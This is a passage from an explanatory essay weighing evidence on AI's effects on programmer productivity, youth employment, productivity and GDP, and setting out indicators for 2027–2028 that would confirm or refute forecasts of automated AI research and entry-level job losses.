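METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

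In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants all tried to make the same AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task solves the problem of missing tasks, but the study compared only two AI models, with no group working without AI. The task also had an exact score, so the result is weak evidence about programming where part of the job is deciding what to build.

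### Payrolls and national output

The most worrying evidence about jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared the occupations most exposed to AI with those least exposed, allowing for each employer's overall growth or decline. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak by July 2025. More experienced workers in the same occupations mostly kept their jobs.

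AI is a plausible cause of the decline in employment among young people in these occupations, but it may not be the only one. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had just hired far too many people. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline when they left out technology companies, and it was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, not to help them learn or check their work.

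Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, covering 11 occupations, including programmers and accountants, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect of chatbots on pay or hours larger than about 1%. But their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and an average for existing workers might not reflect employers' decisions to hire fewer beginners. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

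Federal Reserve economists reached a similar judgment using data available by about June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's effects on the American labour market as small and somewhat mixed, and its effect on productivity as small. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

AI has had a clearer effect on spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending equalled 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American output, so GDP was about 0.3% higher. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, GDP was about 0.6% higher and the unemployment rate about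 0.3 percentage points lower.

These figures measure the effect of building and investing in AI, but not the effect of using it. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but considers them "debatable and not large". So the best-measured effect of AI on American unemployment so far is a slight decrease. That could change quickly if agents began to replace people or the boom ended.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

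The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is fairly easy to check, because AI companies pay human researchers extremely well. If the companies are still competing to hire them at the end of 2027, the forecast will have failed. If a leading company has stopped hiring researchers while its models improve faster than before, that would be strong evidence for the forecast. A company's announcement that it has automated research would be much weaker evidence.

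Repeating METR's assessment at other companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual. Progress at three or more times the old pace in late 2027 would support the argument that faster research speeds up later research, and a return to about 1.3 times would count against it. It would also help to know whether agents can invent a good training method they have never seen, or write a research paper that experts in the subject accept.

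For Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs to come true by May 2030, those jobs would have to decline by about 18% a year from roughly their present level, and about a third would be gone by December 2028. The decline could start late and then be faster, but steady or rising employment among young office workers in the payroll records for December 2028 would make the forecast look very doubtful. A fall in employment that spread to experienced workers, and to companies unaffected by the technology industry's earlier hiring, would support it. Growth in output per hour of 4% or 5% a year, instead of the post-war average of about 2%, would also support it if office employment fell at the same time.

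One missed date should change opinions only moderately. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If it doesn't happen, they had given that outcome 50% and 95% respectively, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 in the sceptic's favour. A reader who had trusted both equally should then trust the sceptic about twice as much as the other forecaster. If it does happen, the ratio is 10 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour.
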